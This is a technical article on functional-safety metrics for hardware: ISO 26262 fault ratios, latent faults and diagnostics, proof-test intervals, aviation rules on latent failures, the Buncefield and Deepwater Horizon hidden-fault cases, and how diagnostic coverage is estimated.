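The part contributes 1 FIT of residual faults and 99 FIT of detected multiple-point faults. The mechanism contributes 20 FIT of latent faults. The total is 120 FIT, so:

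SPFM = 1 − 1/120 = 99.2%

LFM = 1 − 20/(120 − 1) = 83%

The design meets the SPFM target for ASIL D but misses the LFM target of 90%. If the designer adds a self-test that finds 90% of the mechanism's failures, only 2 FIT remain latent:

LFM = 1 − 2/119 = 98%

A much weaker self-test would be enough. The design can have up to 11.9 FIT of latent faults and still reach 90%, so the self-test needs to find only 8.1 of the mechanism's 20 FIT, or about 41%. The high rate of detected failures in the monitored part makes up for the failures that the test misses.

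ISO also lets the designer skip the LFM calculation by showing that diagnostics reveal at least 90% of the latent faults (for ASIL D) in each part whose failure could disable a safety mechanism. In the example, the self-test would then have to find 18 FIT instead of 8.1. This is stricter, but it prevents high coverage in one part from offsetting low coverage in another.

A safety mechanism can often cause harm when it fails. In *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues examined a small buffer memory with an error-correcting decoder. Data leaving the memory pass through part of the decoder, and about half of the possible faults in that part could violate a safety goal directly. Engineers have to count these as single-point or residual faults, so adding a safety mechanism can also add to the faults that SPFM measures.

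### Mistakes and weaknesses in the ratios

Some web pages give incorrect formulas for LFM. Systems Synapse, for example, subtracts safe faults in the denominator instead of single-point and residual faults. This makes almost no difference in the worked example, because it has no safe faults. If the part had another 100 FIT of safe faults, the correct LFM without a self-test would be 1 − 20/219, or 91%, which meets the ASIL D target. The Systems Synapse formula would still give 83%.

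Another page, *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, divides the undetected latent faults by all latent faults. With the 90% self-test, this gives 90% instead of 98%. The result is close to the coverage figure in ISO's stricter alternative, but it is not the LFM. The page also lists the SPFM target for ASIL B as 97%, which is actually the ASIL C target.

Even with the correct formula, adding 100 FIT of safe faults brings the design above the target without making a failed mechanism easier to detect. SFF has the same problem. SPFM can improve in a similar way because the mechanism's own 20 FIT enlarge the denominator, so 98.8% coverage would be enough for an SPFM of 99% in the worked example.

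ISO tries to limit this by counting only safety-related hardware. In a note, it says reviewers should check whether unnecessary hardware in a safety mechanism has skewed the SPFM. In another note, it warns that a designer could meet a target by dealing with wires, fuses and connectors, which fail relatively often, while neglecting parts with much lower failure rates. ISO suggests setting separate targets for each kind of hardware.

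Even an honest calculation can mislead a reader who looks only at the percentage. When Grosse and colleagues enlarged their buffer from 16 to 1,024 entries and kept the same decoder, SPFM rose from 90.6% to 97.2% and LFM from 76.6% to 87.5%. Both percentages rose even though the number of possible faults in the unprotected control logic grew from 658 to 17,466, because the protected memory grew even more.

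SPFM and LFM, like SFF, do not change if every failure rate is wrong by the same factor, and ISO lists robustness to uncertain failure rates as one of their purposes. But ISO warns that the metrics will be biased if confidence in the data differs significantly between parts.

### How often double faults cause the violation

LFM measures how much of the failure rate is latent, but not how often a latent fault leads to a violation. To calculate that, Das and Taylor add a second safety mechanism to the steering system, a test that checks at every start whether the relay still switches on and off. They assume one start per hour of operation. If the relay fails between tests, or in a way the test cannot detect, the current check may be unable to disconnect the motor.

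They calculate the probability that the driver chip violates the safety goal during the vehicle's life as:

P_hazard = P_E(1 − X) + P_E·X·[P_SM,T(1 − Y) + P_SM,t·Y]

P_E is the probability that the chip fails dangerously, X is the coverage of the current check, and Y is the coverage of the relay test. P_SM,T is the probability that the relay fails during the vehicle's life, and P_SM,t is the probability that it fails within one test interval. The first term accounts for residual faults and the second for double faults.

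The expression in square brackets is the overall probability that the mechanism has failed, written P_SM below. The formula is the general rule λ(1 − c) + λ·c·(1 − r) with c = X and r = 1 − P_SM.

Using representative values from an automotive system, Das and Taylor found that uncovered faults accounted for 99.98% of the chip's contribution and double faults for only 0.02%. They consider it reasonable to leave double faults out of an early estimate, although this makes the estimate slightly too low. They caution that double faults could contribute significantly in a larger and more complex system.

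Double faults make up more than half of the total once X·P_SM exceeds 1 − X, or in other words once

P_SM > (1 − X)/X

At 90% coverage, the probability that the mechanism has failed would have to exceed 11%. The published split implies a probability of roughly 0.002%, about 5,000 times smaller. Higher coverage lowers the threshold, as the following table shows for a mechanism with a failure rate of 20 FIT and no self-test.

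| Coverage, X | Probability at which double faults take over | Continuous operation needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | About 670 years |
| 99% | 1.0% | About 58 years |
| 99.9% | 0.10% | About 5.7 years |

A car's 9,500 operating hours amount to only 13 months of continuous operation, which is one reason double faults matter so little in the steering example. They matter more in equipment that runs continuously for decades or has an unreliable safety mechanism. They also make up a larger share of the remaining hazard as coverage improves, because fewer failures get past a working mechanism.

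Applying the formula to the worked example raises a doubt about LFM. The mechanism has a 0.00019 probability of failing during the vehicle's life. Without a self-test, double faults add 99 × 0.00019, or about 0.019 FIT, to the 1 FIT of residual faults. With the 90% self-test and hourly starts, they add about 0.002 FIT. The design meets the LFM target only with the self-test, but the self-test lowers the calculated PMHF by less than 2%. Even this overstates its value, because the formula counts double faults in either order, and they are dangerous only when the mechanism fails first.

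The argument for requiring the self-test anyway is that the double-fault calculation is much easier to get wrong. It multiplies two failure rates, so if both are ten times higher than estimated, the result is a hundred times higher. In the example, double faults would rise from 0.019 to 1.9 FIT, while residual faults would rise only from 1 to 10 FIT. Double faults would then make up 16% of the total instead of 2%.

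The multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent. Das and Taylor note that analysts tend to assume that events they have drawn separately in a fault tree are independent, even when the events are correlated. For simplicity, they include only relay faults when calculating the mechanism's failures. But the current check also needs current sensors and software on the microcontroller that sets the motor's assistance. If that microcontroller fails, it could command the wrong current and disable the check at the same time.

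LFM does not detect such dependencies either, but it requires designers to look for failed safety mechanisms even when the calculated chance of a second fault is tiny. It is best understood as a design rule, much like the architectural constraints in IEC 61508, and a poor LFM does not by itself show that a vehicle is likely to have an accident.

### Faults that a mechanism corrects silently

A safety mechanism can work perfectly and still leave a latent fault in the part it protects if it removes the fault's effect without reporting the fault.

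Memory with an error-correcting code is a good example. Microchip's *Principle of Operation* describes a chip that stores 8 check bits with every 64-bit word. If one bit is wrong, the chip identifies it and delivers the correct data, but it can only detect a two-bit error, not correct it. The chip does not write its corrections back to memory, so the wrong bit stays there. The program continues to receive correct data, but a second wrong bit in the same word would make the word unusable.

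The first wrong bit does not count against SPFM, because the mechanism has controlled it. It does count against LFM unless something reports the correction in time. Suppose the mechanism in the worked example controlled the same 99% of failures but reported none of them, and nobody could notice them another way. All 99 FIT would then be latent. Even with the mechanism's 90% self-test, LFM would be 1 − 101/119, or 15%, compared with 98% if the mechanism reports what it corrects.

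In *Innovative approaches to optimize the functional safety analysis*, Tagliabò, Ciappa and colleagues (2016) therefore distinguish mechanisms that detect and control a fault from those that only control its effects. They argue that engineers should treat the two differently when deciding whether the covered part of a fault is latent. The distinction also explains why designers may use ISO's alternative to the LFM calculation only if every relevant mechanism detects faults. ISO assumes that a mechanism that detects a fault in the part it monitors also gives an alert about it. If a mechanism only masks faults, the designer has to calculate the LFM.

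Reports of corrected errors also help reveal faults in the correcting circuit. Grosse and colleagues analysed two configurations of an error-correcting decoder from a car microcontroller. One reported only double-bit errors, and the other also reported the single-bit errors it corrected. The extra reports raised the coverage of latent faults from 15.7% to 47.7% in the part of the decoder that the data pass through, and from 40% to 89.5% in the part that only produces error signals. A likely reason is that a broken decoder often reports single-bit errors that do not exist, which someone collecting the reports could notice.

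Someone or something then has to act on the reports. eeNews Europe's *Flash memory and the demands of the automotive functional safety* recommends logging the location of each error and retiring a block of memory once its errors pass a threshold. Repeated corrections in one block may mean its cells are weak and could fail early. The threshold keeps the system from retiring a block over one stray error.

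A lack of error reports can mean that the memory is working or that the correction circuit has failed. The chip described in Microchip's *Fault Injection and Fault Capture* can test which is true by flipping one or two bits at a chosen address and capturing details of the resulting error. If the circuit does not respond correctly to this artificial fault, it probably won't respond correctly to a real one.

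### Diagnosing the diagnostics under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 gives designers credit for diagnostics, but its second edition says little about what happens when the diagnostics fail. Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics* notes that manufacturers must state the diagnostics' failure rate and failure modes in the safety manual. But part 2 does not seem to set requirements for checking the diagnostics themselves, such as an equivalent of the safe failure fraction (SFF). Analog Devices assumes that customers are meant to use the failure data to detect failed diagnostics, but finds the purpose unclear.

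A three-state model shows why this gap matters. In state 0, everything works. In state 1, the diagnostics have failed silently but the safety function still works. In state 2, the safety function has an undetected dangerous failure. The system moves directly from state 0 to state 2 at rate λ_D(1 − DC), because working diagnostics catch the other dangerous failures. From state 1 it reaches state 2 at the full rate λ_D, which is 1/(1 − DC) times as high.

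| DC | Increase in the undetected dangerous failure rate when the diagnostics are dead |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

When the diagnostics of the vessel's pressure sensor fail, the sensor's rate of undetected dangerous failures rises from 60 to 600 FIT. Its true SFF falls from 94% to 40%, which is too low for any SIL without redundancy. The plant's documents would still list it as suitable for SIL 2.

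How much this raises the average risk depends on how reliable the diagnostics are and how long they can stay broken. Analog Devices notes that under the second edition, diagnostics may automatically count as safety-related, and so have to meet the standard's requirements, if their manufacturer claims a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour (10,000 FIT). This gives manufacturers an odd incentive not to claim a lower rate. If the sensor's diagnostics failed at 10⁻⁵ per hour and nobody checked them for 20 years, they would be broken for about half of that time on average, and the sensor's average undetected failure rate would be about 345 FIT instead of 60. Most diagnostics are probably far more reliable than that, but users could not tell from the manufacturer's claim alone.

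Machinery standards already go further. Analog Devices reports that ISO 13849 assumes the diagnostics' dangerous failure rate is at most half that of the safety function. IEC 62061 treats diagnostics as separate functions that must match the safety function in hourly rate of dangerous failure and in systematic capability, a measure of protection against design faults. If they don't, they need testing every two years, assuming a ten-year proof test interval. A March 2026 amendment to the standard makes explicit that diagnostic functions must meet the requirements for systematic safety integrity (IEC, 2026).

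The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring similar rules to the general standard. IEC's 2025 draft of part 2 adds clause 7.4.12 on diagnostic functions. Analog Devices' *Are Some Diagnostics Self-checking?* explains that the draft requires diagnostics to have a systematic capability and to be checked by further diagnostics. The required "diagnostic safe failure fraction" (DSFF) is at most 60% or 90%, depending on the case. For a SIL 3 function without redundancy, the safety function needs an SFF of 99% and its diagnostics need a DSFF of 90%.

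In *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), Gofore welcomes the clarification and hopes it will end the frequent arguments about "diagnostics of diagnostics" during third-party assessments. Some may continue, because designers can meet the DSFF requirement without adding hardware if most failures of the diagnostics reveal themselves.

Analog Devices gives the example of a 16-bit checksum that protects data on a communications link. The receiver recalculates the checksum and shuts the system down if the result differs from the one it received. If the calculating circuit breaks, it has only about one chance in 65,536 of producing the right value by accident, so almost every such failure causes a shutdown. The comparing circuit is more of a problem because it could get stuck at "no difference". Analog Devices assumes that the calculating circuit is ten times as large as the comparing circuit. Even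 if every failure of the comparing circuit stayed hidden, about 91% of all failures would still be detected, which is just above the 90% requirement.

Self-checking can depend on how the equipment operates. In another of the company's examples, a measuring circuit monitors an output signal that normally varies. If the circuit gets stuck at one reading, the next change in the signal exposes it. But if the signal stays constant for a year, the stuck reading looks correct throughout, and the output circuit could fail during that time.

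In practice, the probabilities usually justify ending the chain of diagnostics early instead of adding a test for every test. In the worked example, a failed self-test matters only if the self-test, the mechanism and the monitored part all fail, in that order. If the failures are independent, this sequence is far less likely than a residual fault. It becomes more likely if all three share a power supply or clock.

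A watchdog timer shows why some diagnostics must themselves be tested. The timer restarts a processor unless the processor resets it at regular intervals. A healthy processor always resets the timer before it runs out, so a failed watchdog looks the same as a working one. To tell them apart, the processor must deliberately stop resetting the timer at a moment when a restart is safe. If the watchdog works, it will restart the processor.

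## Periodic tests and fail-safe design for faults that diagnostics miss

Withholding the reset signal to see whether a watchdog reacts is a small proof test. The pressure vessel needs larger tests, because its shut-off valve has no diagnostics and could stay seized for years without anyone knowing. How much these tests help depends on how often staff run them and which faults they reveal. Some designs depend less on finding faults, because they go to the safe state whenever power or a signal disappears.

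### Failure on demand between perfect tests

Suppose that staff test a safety function every τ hours, that each test reveals every dangerous fault, and that they repair what they find at once. At a time t after a test, the probability that the function has failed is

1 − e^(−λ_DU·t) ≈ λ_DU·t

The approximation is good as long as λ_DU·t is small. The probability climbs in nearly a straight line, from zero just after one test to λ_DU·τ just before the next. Its average is half the peak:

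PFDavg ≈ λ_DU·τ/2

With λ_DU = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests (τ = 8,760 hours), PFDavg is 0.0044, in the SIL 2 band. The earlier vessel calculations, in which faults stayed hidden for half a year on average, also correspond to yearly tests.

The vessel's whole shut-off function has a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and its owner needs a PFDavg of 0.002 or lower. According to the formula, a test every 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) would be enough. But if each test takes four hours, and the pump keeps running while the function is switched off, the vessel is unprotected for another 4/2,000, or 0.002, of the time, which brings the total to 0.004. Any other interval would give a higher total, because more frequent tests would add more unprotected time than they removed by finding faults sooner, and less frequent tests would leave faults in place for longer. The plant can meet the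 limit only if it stops the pump during tests or shortens them to an hour.

A second valve in series helps much more if technicians test each valve separately. With yearly tests, one valve with a dangerous failure rate of 1,200 FIT has a PFDavg of 0.0053. Two such valves that fail independently have a PFDavg of about (λ_DU·τ)²/3, or 0.00004. If technicians instead signal both valves to close and check only that the gas stops, one seized valve goes unnoticed as long as the other works. The pair's PFDavg over 15 years is then about 0.0007, nearly 20 times higher than with separate tests.

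### Tests that miss some faults

Most real tests are incomplete. Potter, Kalkanlı and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Repairable Hardware Systems with Partial Coverage*, note that cost and time often force engineers to test only part of a system. For a valve, the cheap option is a partial-stroke test, which moves the valve a little way and back without interrupting production. The test can reveal a seized stem, but not whether the valve would leak when closed.

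Proof test coverage, C_PT, is the share of λ_DU that a proof test can reveal. The faults that the test misses stay in place until someone replaces or completely overhauls the equipment after a time T, so PFDavg has two parts:

PFDavg ≈ C_PT·λ_DU·τ/2 + (1 − C_PT)·λ_DU·T/2

The second part can easily dominate, because T is usually much longer than τ. The following table uses λ_DU = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

| Proof test coverage | Test interval | Replacement after | PFDavg | Share from faults no test finds | Level |
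|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 15 years | 0.0044 | 0% | SIL 2 |
| 70% | 1 year | 15 years | 0.023 | 87% | SIL 1 |
| 70% | 1 month | 15 years | 0.020 | 99% | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 1 year | 15 years | 0.0105 | 63% | SIL 1 |
| 95% | 1 year | 15 years | 0.0074 | 44% | SIL 2 |
| 70% | 1 year | 5 years | 0.0096 | 68% | SIL 2 |

Reducing coverage from 100% to 70% makes the function about five times as likely to fail on demand. Testing twelve times as often barely helps, since the extra tests miss the same faults. Improving coverage or replacing equipment earlier helps far more.

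The function's probability of failure also rises over time, which the average hides. With 70% coverage and yearly tests, the probability averages 0.0044 in the first year but about 0.04 in the fifteenth, even though the plant's records would show fifteen passed tests.

Merten (2025), in *Safety: Understanding SIL, Cpt and PFDavg*, gives typical coverage as 85 to 95% for pressure transmitters, 95 to 99% for logic solvers and 50 to 95% for valves. A valve's manufacturer might claim 65% for a partial-stroke test and 90% for a full-stroke test, but these claims hold only if the plant uses the test procedure that the manufacturer assumed. Merten uses the formula above, but the worked example contains an arithmetic error. For coverages of 55% and 95%, it gives PFDavg values of 0.0104 (SIL 1) and 0.0021 (SIL 2). The printed expressions actually evaluate to 0.064 and 0.015, which are both SIL 1.

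The two-part formula assumes that faults arise at random over the years. But a systematic fault may be there from the first day, or a test may introduce one. Suppose a technician closes a small valve to isolate the vessel's pressure sensor, then tests the sensor with a hand pump. The sensor passes, but if the technician forgets to reopen the valve, the sensor cannot register the vessel's pressure until the next test. If this happens after one test in 500, it adds 0.002 to the PFDavg, which is the owner's entire allowance. More frequent tests would not reduce this figure, because they would create more opportunities to forget. Hauge and colleagues include a separate term for "test independent failures" in their method, alongside the usual PFD.

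### Designs that act without identifying the fault

A fail-safe design reaches the safe state when it loses something it depends on. The best-known form is de-energise-to-trip. For the vessel, electrical power would hold the shut-off valve open against a spring. A cut cable, a blown fuse or a dead power supply would let the spring close the valve, without anyone having to work out which fault had occurred.

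Suppose the cable and power supply fail at a combined rate of 500 FIT. If the valve needed power to close, these failures would be hidden and dangerous, and with yearly tests they would add 0.0022 to the PFDavg. With de-energise-to-trip, they add nothing to the PFDavg, but a company with 1,000 vessels gets four or five more false stops a year. A brief power cut at one site could also close all the valves there at once. Designers therefore tend to choose energise-to-trip where a false action would be dangerous or very expensive, such as flooding a room with fire-extinguishing gas.

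If the valve stem has seized, the spring cannot move the valve even when the power is cut. If the sensor is stuck at 8 bar, the logic unit reads a normal pressure and leaves the power on. A short circuit can also keep the valve energised after the logic unit switches it off.

Watchdog timers apply the same idea to software. If the logic unit's program hangs, it stops resetting the watchdog, which can then cut the valve's power, whether the cause was a software bug or a damaged chip. The designer has to choose how long the watchdog waits for a reset. Suppose the program normally resets it every 50 milliseconds. If one cycle in a billion takes longer than the time limit although nothing is wrong, each vessel will have a false stop about every 19 months. A longer limit avoids most of these stops but uses up more of the time available for reaching the safe state.

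A watchdog shows only that the resets are arriving, so it won't detect that a program's pressure limit is set to 15 bar instead of 10. If a separate routine generates the resets, they may continue even after the part of the program that checks the pressure has stopped. Designers can reduce this problem by allowing a reset only after the program has completed its essential steps, and by having the watchdog also react to resets that come too early.

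Scheduled replacement removes hidden faults without finding them. In the table, replacing the equipment every five years instead of every fifteen lowers the PFDavg from 0.023 to 0.0096, even though the proof test is no better. This works even for parts that do not wear out, because it limits how long an undetected failure can remain. Replacement causes no false stops, but it requires planned stops, new parts and labour. It leaves in place any fault that arises between replacements and any design fault that the new part shares with the old one. Someone can also install the new part incorrectly, so it needs a thorough test before the plant relies on it.

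### How aviation limits hidden failures

Aviation regulators have gone further than the latent fault metric by limiting the probability that a latent failure is present, which in practice limits how long it may remain. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for the design of transport aeroplanes, took effect on September 26, 2024. The FAA explained that its previous regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane with a latent failure that could contribute to a catastrophic accident, and did not require inspections for such failures.

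The rule defines a "significant latent failure" as one that would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more other specific failures or events. A catastrophic condition would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical. Where that is impractical, they must minimise how long the failure can stay hidden. According to the FAA's guidance, one acceptable way to do this is to show that the failure would not stay hidden for more than one flight. The requirement does not apply if the system would still meet the probability targets for catastrophic and hazardous conditions with the latent failure present.

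Stricter conditions apply where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

- adding more fault tolerance is impractical
- once any single latent failure has occurred, the average probability that later active failures complete the catastrophe is "remote", which is on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

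The last condition limits the time between inspections. If a backup actuator has a hidden failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, the probability that it has failed reaches 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 flight hours. A manufacturer who calculates the probability at the end of the interval, when it is highest, must schedule an inspection at least that often.

These conditions apply in addition to the older requirement that a catastrophic condition be "extremely improbable", on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. That requirement applies to an average, so a dangerous combination of failure rates can still meet it. Suppose a primary control fails at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour and its backup is broken, without anyone knowing, 10% of the time. The product is 10⁻⁹, but at any moment about one aeroplane in ten has no working backup. The 1-in-1,000 limit rules this out. If instead the primary fails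 at 10⁻⁴ per hour and the backup is broken 0.001% of the time, the product is the same, but the few aeroplanes with a broken backup face ten times the "remote" limit on every flight.

The FAA originally proposed a 1-in-1,000 limit for all significant latent failures, with exceptions where it was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even to a failure that is dangerous only in combination with three or four others. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance and kept it as a requirement only for failures that are dangerous in combination with one other.

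Where safety depends on finding a hidden failure, the manufacturer must establish "certification maintenance requirements", which are scheduled tasks that operators must carry out, and list them among the aeroplane's airworthiness limitations. The rule applies to manufacturers seeking certification, so it does not by itself change older designs. Europe adopted similar criteria in January 2020, and the FAA expected its rule to add little cost because US manufacturers already had to meet the European criteria.

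### Buncefield: a test that could leave the switch disabled

On the night of December 10, 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, describes two protections against overfilling. A gauge displayed the petrol level in the control room and triggered alarms as the level rose. An independent high-level switch, set higher than those alarms, was supposed to close the pipeline valves automatically. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., so its alarms could not sound, and the switch later failed to respond. The tank was overflowing by 5:37. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. The accident injured over 40 people but killed no one, and the fire lasted five days.

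The fault in the gauge was evident, because it had stuck 14 times since August 31, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, but neither they nor the maintenance contractor established why it kept sticking. Whenever it stuck while the tank was filling, the switch was the only automatic protection left.

The switch did have a hidden fault. When the tank was too full, its floating lid was meant to lift a weight, which would raise a magnet and activate the switch. Technicians could imitate this by raising a test lever, which had to be horizontal in normal use. The manufacturer had designed the device to detect low levels as well, so the lever could also move down, which disabled the high-level function. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor installed the switch without it on July 1, 2004, apparently because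 its staff thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering.

For the next 17 months, technicians left the lever unsecured after the periodic tests, either already in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that the switch was often inoperable during its service.

The periodic test could miss this fault because it started by raising the lever out of the disabled position. A switch that had been useless a minute earlier could then pass. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, while operating staff said otherwise. Checking the lever's position before and after each test would have revealed the fault, but nobody at the site knew how much the position mattered. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from moving below horizontal, which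 removes the fault without relying on anyone remembering to fit a padlock.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes a similar problem at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion occurred in 2005. Technicians there usually tested a high-level alarm by pushing its float up with a metal rod, which could not show whether the float would rise with the liquid. The alarm's manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level, which would have tested this. The alarm did not sound on the day of the accident, probably because of a defect in the float.

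### Deepwater Horizon: redundancy that concealed its own faults

The Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on April 20, 2010, while the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was preparing to leave it. Eleven people died. On the seabed was a blowout preventer, a stack of devices for sealing the well. It included a pair of blades called the blind shear ram, which could cut the drillpipe and close the well. An automatic "deadman" system was supposed to trigger the ram if the rig's electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure were all lost.

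Two control pods, called blue and yellow, could each trigger the ram. Each pod contained two computers, and any one of the four should have been enough. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found hidden faults in both pods:

| Pod | Wiring fault | Battery fault | Likely effect on April 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Missing or disconnected wires falsely indicated that power and communications from the rig had failed | The pod ran on its 27-volt battery until this was empty | The pod could not act |
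| Yellow | The two coils of a critical valve worked against each other, so the valve stayed shut if both had power | A 9-volt battery for one of the two computers was too weak | Only one coil had power, so the valve opened |

The yellow pod probably worked only because its two faults cancelled each other out. The Board thinks the cold at the seabed had probably stopped the weak battery from working on April 20. In the first test of the pod after the accident, on the surface in May 2010, the miswired valve did not open. After the recovery of the blowout preventer that September, investigators triggered the pod's deadman sequence three more times. In the first of these tests, the ram did not close until the weak battery had failed. In the other two, it closed without delay. All three tests would count as successes if judged only by whether the ram closed.

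These hidden faults were probably not the reason the well stayed open. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers it most likely that the yellow pod automatically activated the ram on April 20, but the drillpipe had buckled and was partly outside the blades. On this account, the ram punctured the pipe without sealing the well, which restarted a flow the crew had stopped minutes earlier with another device. Several earlier investigations reached different conclusions about when the ram closed, and the Board could not rule out every alternative. The accident is therefore better evidence of how easily such faults escape detection than of the harm they cause.

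No one knows how long the faults had existed. They were there before the crew lowered the blowout preventer to the well, and the blue pod's battery was empty before the day of the accident. But investigators did not run tests to find out when or how the wires got into that condition. Internal emails suggest that workers rebuilt the yellow pod's valve on the rig, and the rig's owner, Transocean, could not find a record that the valve was tested after the rebuild.

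Transocean and Cameron, the manufacturer, both had instructions for testing a rebuilt valve by powering its two coils together. This would have exposed the error, because the miswired valve would have stayed shut. Cameron's factory test also checked each of the four computers separately. It cut the power and communications, waited 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happened, and removed the hydraulic pressure, then repeated the procedure in the opposite order. With the blue pod's faulty wiring, the system would have acted during a waiting period, when it should have done nothing.

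The weekly tests on the rig could not reveal the problem in the yellow pod because they closed the ram at low pressure, using a different valve from the one the deadman system used. US regulations did not require testing the high-pressure function, and neither regulations nor industry guidance required testing the deadman system. Frequent high-pressure tests might have worn out the ram, although the Board thought tests at a suitable interval were possible. The crew also had no way to monitor the batteries. A 2003 study for the US regulator had warned that the first sign of a broken deadman system would be its failure to operate when needed.

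The industry's later standard calls for a test of the whole system, in which staff cut the electrical and hydraulic supplies and check that the deadman sequence runs. With good batteries, the Deepwater Horizon's system could have passed this test despite the wiring faults in both pods, because one working computer is enough to run the sequence. As with the two shut-off valves, staff have to test each channel separately to know whether any redundancy is left.

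The system was also not fail-safe in the de-energise-to-trip sense, because it needed its own batteries to react to a loss of power from the rig. A ram that closed whenever its batteries ran down would have avoided this weakness, but it could have cut the drillpipe during normal work. Such a false stop would be very expensive, which probably helps explain why the system waited for three separate losses before it acted. The wiring error in the yellow pod had a cheaper remedy. The Board suggested colour-coded plugs or, better, connectors that workers cannot assemble the wrong way round.

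## How coverage figures are estimated and which faults they leave out

The calculations so far have assumed a figure for diagnostic coverage, such as 90% for the pressure sensor's self-tests. Engineers can estimate such a figure by analysing a design part by part, looking up a default value in a standard, causing faults on purpose, or counting failures in service. Each method depends on a list of faults that somebody has thought of or seen, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the list is incomplete.

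### Failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis

The most common method is failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). Engineers developed it in the late 1980s by adding failure rates and diagnostics to an older technique for listing how parts can fail. The inputs are a parts list, a database of failure rates and a description of the diagnostics. For each way a part can fail, the engineer works out the effect on the whole product and estimates what fraction of those failures the diagnostics detect. The totals give λ_S, λ_DD and λ_DU, which the engineer uses to calculate the DC and the safe failure fraction (SFF).

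For the pressure sensor, a much simplified analysis of the dangerous failures might look like this:

| Part and failure | Dangerous rate (FIT) | Estimated detection | Detected (FIT) | Undetected (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing element sticks or reads low | 90 | 60% | 54 | 36 |
| Amplifier or converter gives a wrong value | 210 | 90% | 189 | 21 |
| Processor or memory fails | 300 | 99% | 297 | 3 |
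| Total | 600 | 90% | 540 | 60 |

One wrong estimate can change the result. If the self-tests actually detect none of the sensing element's failures, the sensor's DC falls to 81% and its SFF to 89%. Without redundancy, the sensor would then be limited to SIL 1 instead of SIL 2.

A missing row can cause a larger error. Suppose the narrow pipe connecting the sensor to the vessel clogs at a rate of 200 FIT, trapping gas at 8 bar. The self-tests find nothing wrong because the sensor correctly measures the trapped gas. The true DC is then 540/800, or 67.5%, and the rate of undetected dangerous failures is 260 FIT instead of 60. The sensor's manufacturer can reasonably leave out the pipe because it is not part of the product, but the plant's owner then has to add it and may not realise this.

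Whether a failure counts as safe or dangerous also depends on the application. A sensor that reads too high fails safely in the vessel's shut-off function, but dangerously in a function that must act when the pressure is too low. Analysts therefore often record first what the product does, such as "reads high" or "freezes", and decide later whether this is dangerous in a particular plant. The failure rates can also be wrong. Comparisons with field data have shown that maintenance procedures affect how often and how products fail.

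*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) reports that FMEDA is still largely done by hand in spreadsheets. It proposes, but does not test, using language models to draft the tables from design documents, with a structured database of requirements and evidence to guard against invented entries. Such a model might flag a missing row, but it could also repeat omissions from earlier analyses.

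### Default tables

The low, medium and high limits on DC come from tables of diagnostic techniques in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. A designer can look up a figure knowing only which technique the product uses. The lookup is quick and makes implausible figures harder to claim, but it does not measure how well the technique works in a particular product.

A parity bit, for example, is an extra bit that records whether the number of ones in a memory word is odd or even. A parity check detects any single flipped bit but misses any two flipped bits in the same word. If a broken address line makes the memory deliver the wrong word, the check usually passes because that word has its own correct parity bit. The tables rate parity as low coverage (60%). The true figure could be close to 100% in a memory where nearly all faults affect single bits, and far below 60% in one where addressing faults are common.

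IEC 61508 also specifies which faults a designer must assume for each level of coverage. To claim 60% for variable memory, the designer has to consider only data and addresses that are stuck at a fixed value. To claim 99%, the designer must also consider memory cells that interfere with each other and several kinds of addressing fault. The two percentages are therefore shares of different lists of faults, and detecting 99% of the shorter list is not enough to claim 99% coverage.

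### Fault injection

Engineers can check such estimates by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and counting how many the diagnostics detect. They usually do this in a simulation of the chip running a typical program, using a list of possible faults.

Injecting every fault is the most accurate approach, but *RESCUE* (Jenihhin, Hamdioui and colleagues, 2019) found it unfeasible for medium and large circuits. A fault-injection campaign typically takes hundreds of thousands of detailed simulations, and a design can have millions of components that might fail. Engineers therefore often inject a random sample of faults. If the diagnostics detect 900 of 1,000 sampled faults, the 95% confidence interval for the coverage is about 88% to 92%. If they detect all 299 faults in a sample, the engineer can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99%. These estimates apply only to the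 list of faults from which the engineer drew the sample, and only if the sample reflects how often each fault occurs.

Some faults on the list can never affect the chip in normal use. Suppose the diagnostics detect 8,100 of 10,000 faults, and the engineer judges that 1,000 of the others are harmless. Excluding these raises the coverage from 81% to 90%. Jenihhin and colleagues consider it crucial to identify such faults, because otherwise the estimate is wrong. But wrongly excluding faults inflates the coverage figure, which favours the designer. If 500 of the excluded faults could do harm after all, the true figure is about 85%.

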